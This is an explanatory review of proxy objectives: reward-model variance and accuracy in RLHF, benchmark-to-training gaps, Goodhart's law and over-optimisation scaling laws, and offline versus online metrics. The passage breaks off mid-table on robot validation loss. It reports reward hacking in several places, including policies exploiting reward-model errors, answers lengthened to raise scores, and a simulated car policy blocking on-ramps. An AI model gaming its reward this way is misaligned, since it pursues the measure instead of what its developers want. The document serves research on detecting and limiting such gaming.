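The constant depends on the size of the improvement, the length of the answers, the strength of the KL penalty and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. Reducing the variance to a thousandth of its value makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score.

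The gradient shrinks with the variance for any policy that chooses tokens through a softmax. A small gradient could still allow fast training if it grew quickly after a few steps, but the proof shows that the higher derivatives are also small, which prevents this.

Another theorem covers policies with a separate logit for every answer, as in the example. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to improve the true reward, and a very inaccurate one with which training improves it quickly. The inaccurate model scores one good answer much higher than everything else and can rank nearly all the other pairs wrongly, so with 1,000 possible answers its accuracy could be as low as 0.2%.

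The best reward model can also depend on the policy. Suppose P and Q are both good answers, but one reward model gives a high score only to P and another only to Q. A policy that often writes P but almost never writes Q will learn quickly from the first model and very slowly from the second. The second model is better for a policy that often writes Q but almost never writes P, so no single ranking of reward models is right for every policy.

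The theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. The results that compare reward models prove only that reward models can differ in this way, not how often ordinary ones do.

### The experiment with Pythia-2.8B

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true reward because collecting human judgements for every answer would have been expensive.

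They trained five reward models on preferences that ArmoRM had labelled. The models differed in the share of training pairs that came from the policy itself (on-policy pairs) rather than from an existing collection of answers by other models. They built a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave perfect accuracy but low variance. They also trained the policy directly on the true reward. Before training, they put all the rewards on the same scale so that differences in variance would not just reflect different units.

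| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a reward model could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. This fits the theory, since the true reward had a lower variance than any of the five trained models.

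After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, but the accuracy used in that average was measured on answers from other models as well as the policy's own.

These correlations rest on few data points. The experiment used seven rewards, but the published rank correlations match a calculation that leaves out the true reward, and one of the remaining six was designed to illustrate the argument. With six independent points, the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98.

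The results from the five trained models alone cannot separate the two explanations, because the models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's answers, and the correlation between the two measures is above 0.99. The low correlation for accuracy therefore depends on the compressed reward. The experiment confirms that an accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly, but it provides little evidence of how often developers will encounter such a model.

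Which reward model looks most accurate can depend on whose answers are used to measure accuracy. Of the five reward models, the one trained without on-policy pairs was the most accurate on other models' answers and the least accurate on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward.

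High variance does not guarantee a better policy either. In another experiment, the researchers trained several policies with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but not the largest gains in true reward, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model differed from policy to policy, as the theory predicts.

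Accuracy still matters for longer training, because a more accurate reward model usually has fewer errors for the policy to exploit. In the Pythia experiment, policies trained on learned reward models stopped improving on the true reward sooner than policies trained on the true reward itself, and their true reward could eventually fall.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises their variance, but it did not change the pattern in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues. In the four-answer example, multiplying model A's scores by 45 would make its first step as effective as model B's. But real training estimates the gradient from a sample of answers, and multiplying the scores also amplifies the noise in that estimate. Razin and colleagues suggest that training reward models to leave larger gaps between the scores of good and bad answers may work better.

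### Benchmark scores and later results

Developers often choose a public reward model by its score on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a new benchmark and tests how well a reward model's score on it predicts later performance. The benchmark contains 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished requests from real users, in six areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%.

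For best-of-N, the benchmark predicted performance well. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each question in seven sets of tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average test score of its selected answers was 0.87.

The researchers chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones answered so many of the questions correctly that the choice between 16 answers made less difference. The correlation may therefore be lower for a stronger model on the same tests.

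Malik and colleagues then used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before PPO, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows the lowest and highest results in each group of reward models. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tests, so their scores are not comparable.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
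|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately made poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Across the 12 reward models in the first two rows, the correlation between the benchmark score and the PPO result is 0.88. Among the nine in the first row, it is about −0.26, and their PPO results differ by only 1.2 points. The benchmark was therefore useful for identifying reward models that were likely to do damage, but not for ranking the rest. The overall correlation is high mainly because of the poor models, as in the earlier example of six models.

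The three Llama-based reward models had the highest scores on the benchmark and in best-of-16. But the one with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, improved the policy by only 0.4 points in PPO, compared with about 6 points for the nine matched models. Other reward-model benchmarks had the same problem in this experiment, so a better set of questions would probably not have solved it.

### Reward models from another lineage

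Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the policy. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained model, so their lineages differ only in later training. The gap remained when the researchers weakened the KL penalty, so the strength of the penalty does not explain it.

The researchers did not test why the mismatch does so much harm. One clue is that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers from the language model they were built on. When the researchers compared scores for eight models' answers to 977 prompts, Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu's answers higher than other reward models did, and the Llama and Qwen families showed the same pattern. A Llama-based reward model might therefore give a higher score to answers that have moved closer to Llama's style without getting better.

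In the best-of-16 results, the Llama-based reward models were good at choosing between Tulu's original answers, so they must have ranked many of them correctly. Their errors may have become more serious as PPO changed those answers. They may also have scored Tulu's answers too closely together, which would slow PPO down without affecting best-of-N. Measuring their accuracy and reward variance during training would help distinguish these explanations.

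The evidence for the lineage effect comes from three reward models and one policy. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each configuration, so their results may not show declines later in training. They recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model from the policy's own lineage, instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

Two newer papers report similar gaps between benchmarks and training. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement instead of only producing a score. The two models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had comparable accuracy on three benchmarks. The researchers used each one to train a Qwen3-8B policy with otherwise identical settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average test score kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed with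 RRM-32B. The comparison is direct, but two reward models are too few to show how often such a collapse occurs.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that larger reward models gave better results on ArenaHard, a test of chat answers, but reward models with higher scores on the original RewardBench did not necessarily give better results. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length was much more stable, and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher. The choice of reward model changed results on programming tests by less than 1%.

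### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that the effect of an error depends on what the policy currently writes. In the four-answer example, model B's ranking of answer 4 above answer 1 has almost no effect on training, because the policy almost never writes answer 4. But model B's ranking of answer 2 above answer 3 eventually leads the policy to the wrong answer. An incorrect score below the policy's average is also usually harmless, because training will make that answer less likely anyway. The exception is when that answer is actually the best one.

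Some reward model errors can even help. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, while a mediocre answer has a true reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%. Many bad answers, each with a reward of −1, share the other 79%. The average reward is then −0.62. By the gradient formula, the best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre answer's rises at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284. The mediocre answer gains so quickly that the best answer's probability initially falls by about 4% of its value per unit of training time.

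Suppose a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a score of −1. The best answer is then the only one with an above-average score, and its probability starts to rise by about 2% per unit of time. Shang and colleagues prove that if the best answer is rare enough at the start, training on the true reward can take arbitrarily longer than training on the incorrect one. The proof covers a single prompt and treats the answers as unrelated. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning to write it may help the policy find the best one.

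The researchers used these ideas to adjust the accuracy measure so that it ignores a ranking error if all the worse answers score below the policy's average for that prompt. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with that gain was still below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

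These correlations are imprecise because there are only 13 reward models per policy. A correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so accuracy could predict policy quality better than it appears to, or not at all. But the correlations were still weak when the researchers measured accuracy on the same prompts they used to train the policy, so a difference between the benchmark's prompts and the training prompts cannot fully explain the weakness.

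The same theory applies when a program assigns the reward. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, one of which could be to start with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, while the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model could learn only that one with partial credit but both with the stricter reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. In some cases with one much easier instruction, however, the model learned both with partial credit and the stricter reward failed, so the model's initial probability of following each instruction does not alone determine which reward is better.

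## What happens when a proxy that does correlate is optimised hard?

When a developer optimises a proxy and the target does not improve, the proxy may never have correlated with the target among the models compared. In half-cheetah, for example, log-likelihood on expert data had a correlation of only 0.07 with reward. The other possibility is that the proxy correlated with the target until the developer optimised it, as Goodhart's law describes.

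Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that any regularity economists observe "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) attributes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Neither version covers how far a proxy can be optimised before it fails, or whether the target then stops improving or gets worse, both of which depend on the proxy's errors.

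### When progress only slows down

Suppose proxy and target scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3, and we measure both in standard deviations from the average. If we pick the candidate with the highest proxy score from 100 random candidates, its proxy score will average 2.5 and its target score 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. With 10,000 candidates, the averages are 3.85 and 1.16.

A developer who watches only the proxy would therefore expect more than three times the real improvement. The best of 100 by proxy also has a below-average target score about 22% of the time, but on average, a wider search always improves the target score. Researchers call the gap between the expected and real improvement regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, which works to some extent because height correlates imperfectly with ability.

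Selection also weakens the correlation between proxy and target. Among the 1% of candidates with the highest proxy scores, it falls from 0.3 to about 0.10, because their proxy scores are close together. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that for normal distributions it approaches zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. A researcher who sees only the selected candidates could conclude that the proxy never tracked the target, even though it helped to find them.

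### What makes progress reverse

Harder optimisation can raise the target score and then lower it if the proxy occasionally makes very large errors. Suppose a proxy scores 999 answers in 1,000 exactly right but gives the other one a huge bonus unrelated to its quality. Whenever the candidates include such an answer, it gets the highest proxy score and is selected, but answers of this kind have an average target score of zero.

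| Candidates | Chance of at least one large error | Average target score of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

A developer who checked this proxy on 200 answers would have an 82% chance of finding no errors at all.

The example imitates a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish between a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, and a strong one, where it does harm. They find the strong version when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the target's. As a rough guide for such cases, they warn against keeping less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation. This is about half the candidates for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Keeping only the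 top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These results assume that the errors are independent of the target. If large errors are more common among bad answers, optimisation can push the target far below its starting level. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a case in which errors with a lighter tail make the target fall faster because of how they depend on the target, so the weight of the tail alone does not determine the outcome.

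Progress can also reverse when the policy leaves the region where the correlation was measured, a failure called extremal Goodhart. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate human drivers. The target is a short total commute and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated under ordinary driving. But a policy trained on speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved freely while the cars behind the blockage stopped completely. Human drivers almost never do this, so data on their behaviour could not have revealed the problem. The same problem arises in control when a planner exploits errors in a world model.

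### The over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, as the target and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons that the gold model had labelled. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked both that model's score and the gold reward.

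They measured the distance from the starting policy as d = √KL. For best-of-N, KL is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.6 for N = 100 and 10 for N = 60,000. Two formulas fitted the gold reward R, measured from its starting value:

- Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-N, setting the slope to zero shows that the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and it returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the peak would be at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

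Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted results well up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β and a higher peak. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimisation, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods.

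Gao and colleagues show that if the target and an independent error are both normally distributed, the target must keep rising with the proxy. The gold reward eventually fell, so something else must have been involved, and they think it was mainly extremal Goodhart. In one of their examples, a reward model learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

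Their experiment can't show how far the gold reward itself differs from what people want. The gold model also labelled every comparison without noise, unlike human labellers.

### What later work confirmed or changed

The reinforcement-learning curve also applies to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the target and found that the formula's typical prediction error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

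The effect of policy size is less settled, with no single trend across studies. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares this result with two others. In one, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion under direct alignment methods. In the other, more capable agents often exploited faulty rewards more.

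Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added a rule for the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had been unable to describe cleanly. In their theoretical model, answers have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL budget of K and a dataset of M comparisons can gain at most

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

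where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit on the gain from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Five hundred times as much data therefore buys only 37% more. The KL budget at which this limit takes over rises from 7.1 to 13.3.

The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for one based on log M and 57.1% for one based on M. The data therefore clearly support slow growth but do not identify its exact form. The researchers simulated optimisation by selecting or reweighting existing answers and used no human labels, so the rule still needs a test with both human preferences and policy training.

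### A definition of reward hacking

Reward hacking usually means that a policy scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true one. A precise definition has to exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies. For example, maximising the negative of the true reward also lowers the true reward, but Laidlaw and colleagues argue that nobody would call this hacking. An earlier definition was too strict about which proxies were unhackable, because it counted only those equivalent to the true reward up to scaling.

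Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before RLHF. They call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. A policy that improves the true reward only a little is therefore disappointing, but it does not count as reward hacking.

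The definition leads to a guarantee. If we measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It equals the ratio of each state-action pair's new probability to its old probability, averaged under the new policy, minus 1.

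For best-of-N with normally distributed proxy scores and r = 0.3, the proxy gain at N = 2 is 0.564 and χ² is 1/3, so the true gain must be at least 0.04. At N = 3, the bound is slightly negative and no longer guarantees a gain. With r = 0.9, it stays positive beyond N = 50. The bound is very cautious, since the target kept improving at any N in the jointly normal example. This is because it must hold for every proxy with the same correlation, including those with damaging errors.

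The bound suggests two changes to the usual KL penalty in RLHF. The first is to replace KL with χ², which more heavily penalises behaviour that was rare under the base policy. If an answer becomes 1,000 times as likely, its ratio enters χ² as 1,000 but KL as ln 1,000, or about 7. The second is to compare how often the policies reach each state and take each action there, not just their choices in a given state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, slightly lowering the insulin dose at each step barely changed the policy's choices but pushed glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

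This table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the scales differ between columns.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
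| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Training without a penalty led to reward hacking in every case. The χ² penalty recovered most of the possible gain in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only about 11% in the pandemic task. In RLHF, where each answer is a single action, comparing choices is the same as comparing states and actions. There, χ² beat KL by only 0.13, less than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues also report each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer normally cannot see.

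### Stopping early and penalising departures

If the target rises and then falls, a developer can stop optimising near the peak, but finding the peak requires measurements of the target or a reliable forecast of it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline if the developer supplies an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards, treated as vectors. If the actual angle exceeds this limit, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

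Lambert says in *Lecture 9* that a KL penalty is the main remedy in practice. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, the penalty acted only like early stopping. It did not improve the gold reward at any given distance of the policy from its starting point. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². A policy can behave as before, except that with probability 10/t it gives an answer with an error above t. This adds at least 10 to its average proxy score. For t = 1,000, the policy changes 1% of its answers and KL is about 0.08. For t = 1,000,000, it changes one answer in 100,000 and KL is about 0.00015. The average proxy score still rises by at least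 10, but the target hardly changes because nearly every answer is the same as before.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward at a KL divergence of 13.35, which is very little reward for that much divergence. These results are reassuring about those two models, but light-tailed scores do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. They also prove that light-tailed errors allow the target to keep improving as the penalty weakens, but only if the errors are independent of the target, which they doubt is true in practice.

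### Ensembles and new reward models

An ensemble combines several reward models and can penalise answers on which they disagree. In the example with large errors, suppose a developer trains three proxy reward models and uses the lowest of their scores. If their errors are independent, all three will overrate the same answer only once in a billion answers, but if they have all learned the same error, this will happen once in 1,000.

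*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends ensembles of reward models as a practical way to estimate uncertainty. Aouad and colleagues cite two experimental papers on ensembles, one of which says in its title that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". We would expect this result if the reward models share some of their errors.

Developers can also collect new preferences as the policy changes and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimated from their curve that splitting the same total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd ln k to the final gold reward. A second round would add 0.69βd, but an eleventh would add only 0.10βd. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining. Gao and colleagues did not test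 their estimate by running several rounds, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It also leaves the α term unchanged, so new reward models would not remove the ordinary shortfall from an imperfect correlation.

### Is objective mismatch a case of Goodhart's law?

Some researchers apply Goodhart's law to almost any gap between a measure and a goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang include overfitting, and Gao and colleagues call it a special case in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. In this broad sense, objective mismatch is also an instance of Goodhart's law. Kwa and colleagues cite Lambert and Calandra's paper on mismatch in RLHF as a study of misspecified rewards.

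In his lecture, Lambert separates over-optimisation from overfitting because an over-optimised model improves its proxy score even on validation data. The definition by Laidlaw and colleagues also requires the proxy to have correlated with the target to begin with. The 2020 definition of objective mismatch does not require this, so by these narrower definitions Goodhart's law covers only part of objective mismatch.

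The narrower usage is more helpful because the remedies differ. Early stopping and penalties can preserve a gain from optimising the proxy, but there is no such gain if the proxy never tracked the target. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a case that is hard to classify, involving a model trained for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. KL divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, accuracy on a set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

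The paper treats this as over-optimisation. However, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards stayed near zero during training, so the proxy may have been poor from the start. If so, a stronger penalty would only have slowed the damage, and the developers would have needed a different reward.

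## Do gains measured offline survive deployment?

Developers of search engines, robots and self-driving cars usually choose a model by its score on recorded data, because testing every candidate on customers or on the road would be slow and sometimes dangerous. This offline score is a proxy for the model's performance in use. But the recordings come from an earlier system or a human operator, and a deployed model's actions change the situations it then faces. An improvement on the recordings may therefore disappear in deployment.

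### The Booking.com study

By 2018, the travel website Booking.com had hundreds of machine learning models and tested all of them in randomised experiments, according to *Learning to Match* (Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi, 2018). In such an experiment, also called an A/B test, the company splits users at random between an old model and a new one, then compares a business measure such as the conversion rate, the share of visitors who make a booking. In 2019, the same three researchers published what they had learned from about 150 of these models.

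Data Science Central's *Surprise* describes a comparison of offline and online gains for 23 models that classify or rank. The offline measure for classifiers was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For rankers it was the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the right item comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. Most of the new versions did better offline, but the correlation between the offline gain and the gain in conversion was −0.1.

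With 23 independent points, the standard 95% confidence interval for this correlation is about −0.49 to 0.33, which rules out a strong link between the two gains but not a moderate one. The result also applies only to improvements to models that already worked. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a summary of the paper, reports that projects introducing machine learning tended to have higher returns than other successful projects.

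The researchers suggested several reasons why offline gains did not carry over. A model may already have captured all the business value available, or it may improve a proxy such as clicks without improving bookings. For example, one model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a visitor was viewing. Visitors clicked, presumably to compare them, but having so many similar choices hurt conversion. Very accurate predictions may also unsettle visitors.

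Another reason is that the two models may disagree on too few visitors for the test to detect a difference. A visitor who gets the same result from both models provides no evidence about which is better, so Booking.com tested only visitors for whom the models disagreed. Suppose a million people visit and 5% of them book. If the models disagree on half the visitors, each model gets 250,000 of them, and the 95% interval around the difference in conversion is ±0.12 percentage points. If the models disagree on only 2%, each gets 10,000 visitors and the interval widens to ±0.6 points, so the test could easily miss a real improvement.

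Offline scores also don't measure speed. When Booking.com slowed its pages by about 30% in an experiment, conversion fell by about 0.5%, so a more accurate model could lose bookings if it takes longer to respond. The other reasons are the researchers' interpretations rather than experimental results.

Jannach and Jugovac (2019) reviewed studies of recommender systems in *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems*. In most of these studies, the algorithm that was most accurate offline did not achieve the best online results. Jannach and Jugovac concluded that each business has to check offline measures for its own case, not that the measures are useless.

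### What recorded clicks leave out

A recommender system influences the clicks that developers later use to evaluate it. Suppose an old system showed item A to 900 randomly chosen users and item B to 100 others:

| | Users shown the item | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Item B | 100 | 20 | 20% |

A common offline test asks a model to predict which item each user clicked. In an example with 90 clicks on item A and 20 on item B, a model that always recommends A is right 82% of the time, while one that always recommends B is right 18% of the time. But B would get twice as many clicks as A if each were shown to every user. The test favours A because the old system showed it more often.

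Jeunen, Rohde and Vasile (2019), in *On the Value of Bandit Feedback for Offline Recommender System Evaluation*, explain that developers often resort to this test when they have no record of which recommendations users saw. With such a record, they can divide the clicks on each item by the share of users who saw it. The estimates are then 100 clicks per 1,000 users for A and 200 for B, which puts the items in the right order. In the paper's simulations, data of this kind reflected online performance more accurately. The estimate gets noisier as fewer users see an item, and there is no estimate for an item nobody saw.

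### Where offline and online results agree

Later studies found much closer agreement between offline and online results at some companies. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of models that rank search results at Amazon. The target was the number of units customers bought. To measure the difference within each pair, the researchers merged the two models' results into a single list and showed it to real customers.

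One of their proxies was normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), calculated on about two million recorded searches. A purchased product in position j adds 1/log₂(1 + j) to a ranking's score, which is 1 at the top, 0.5 in third place and 0.33 in seventh. Dividing by the score of the best possible order puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also tried a version that replaces actual purchases with an estimated probability of purchase. The table shows how often each version, applied to the top ten results, picked the better model.

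| What NDCG rewards | All 114 pairs (95% interval) | 101 pairs with a statistically significant online difference |
|---|---|---|
| Products that customers bought | 94% (88–97%) | 97% (92–99%) |
| Products with a high estimated purchase probability | 73% (64–80%) | 77% (68–84%) |

The first version was right for 98 of the 101 pairs in the last column. It was right for only 9 of the other 13, though the online test could not reliably identify the better model in those pairs. The second version found significant offline differences between slightly more pairs of models, even though it was worse at picking the winner. A significant offline difference is therefore not enough reason to trust the measure.

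These results do not contradict the Booking.com study. Wang and colleagues tested whether the offline measure picked the better model, while the Booking.com researchers asked whether larger offline gains came with larger business gains.

Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, measured the size of the effect at OTTO, an online shop. They trained one recommender with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders, then randomly assigned users to five groups, each with a different balance. The two-week test covered about 26.5 million displayed recommendations. One offline measure, Recall@20, was the share of recorded clicks where the model ranked the clicked item in its top 20. Another, order density, was the share of those correctly predicted items that the user went on to order.

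| Offline measure that rises by 1% | Online measure | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | Click rate | +0.90% | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Recall@20 | Orders per click | −0.20% | −0.37 to −0.04 |
| Order density | Orders per click | +1.26% | 0.33 to 2.19 |
| Recall@20 × order density | Units sold | +0.76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |

Recall@20 is thus a good proxy for clicks, but a higher value comes with fewer orders per click. Clicks per impression rose 0.9% and orders per click fell 0.2%, so orders per impression still rose about 0.7% (1.009 × 0.998 ≈ 1.007).

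All five groups used the same model, so the figures may not hold for a model with a different design. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every impression as independent, although many came from the same users and there were only five different offline scores.

*A Smart Instant Book Filter Model based on Dual-Objective Optimization* (2026) reports another case in which offline and live results agreed, on a platform where guests book stays with hosts. In preliminary results from live tests, changes in bookings were proportional to changes in an offline measure similar to NDCG. Some settings chosen by experts produced more instant bookings than the learned setting but reduced total bookings, so instant bookings alone would have been a poor target.

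Agreement between offline measures and revenue can also vary within one system. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) describes an advertising system that narrows its choices in stages. Offline measures generally tracked revenue more closely at the pre-ranking stage than at the matching stage. The paper links this difference to designs that combine several sources of candidates. If one source contributes little to the final selection, improving it has little effect on revenue.

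### Robots that learn from demonstrations

In imitation learning for robots, developers train a policy to copy the actions of a person operating a robot. They usually use validation loss as a proxy for the robot's success rate. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) found that the success rate could keep rising while validation loss increased substantially. More validation data did not help the researchers choose better policies, so too little data was not the main problem. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) reports that the policy with the lowest validation loss in the 2021 study could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best one.

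As with a world model's log-likelihood, an average over all steps can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose grasping an object takes 5 steps and carrying it takes 95. One policy grasps perfectly but carries the object along a different path, with a squared error of 4 per step. Another has a squared error of only 1 per step while carrying but 10 per step during the grasp, so it drops the object. The second policy fails, yet its average error is lower, at 1.45 compared with 3.8 for the first.

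Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, tested an error measure that counts only the important steps. An AI agent watches each demonstration and marks these steps, such as grasping or inserting an object. The measure also allows for small timing differences and smooths the predicted actions as the robot's controller would. The researchers compared it with ordinary squared error on 27 policies, most of them variants of one large model that turns images and instructions into robot actions, and measured success in simulation on a benchmark of 49 tasks.

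This table shows the rank correlation between error and success, which should be close to −1. The last column shows how far the policy with the lowest ordinary error fell short of the best policy's success rate.

| What differed between the policies | Number | Ordinary error | Critical-interval error | Success lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
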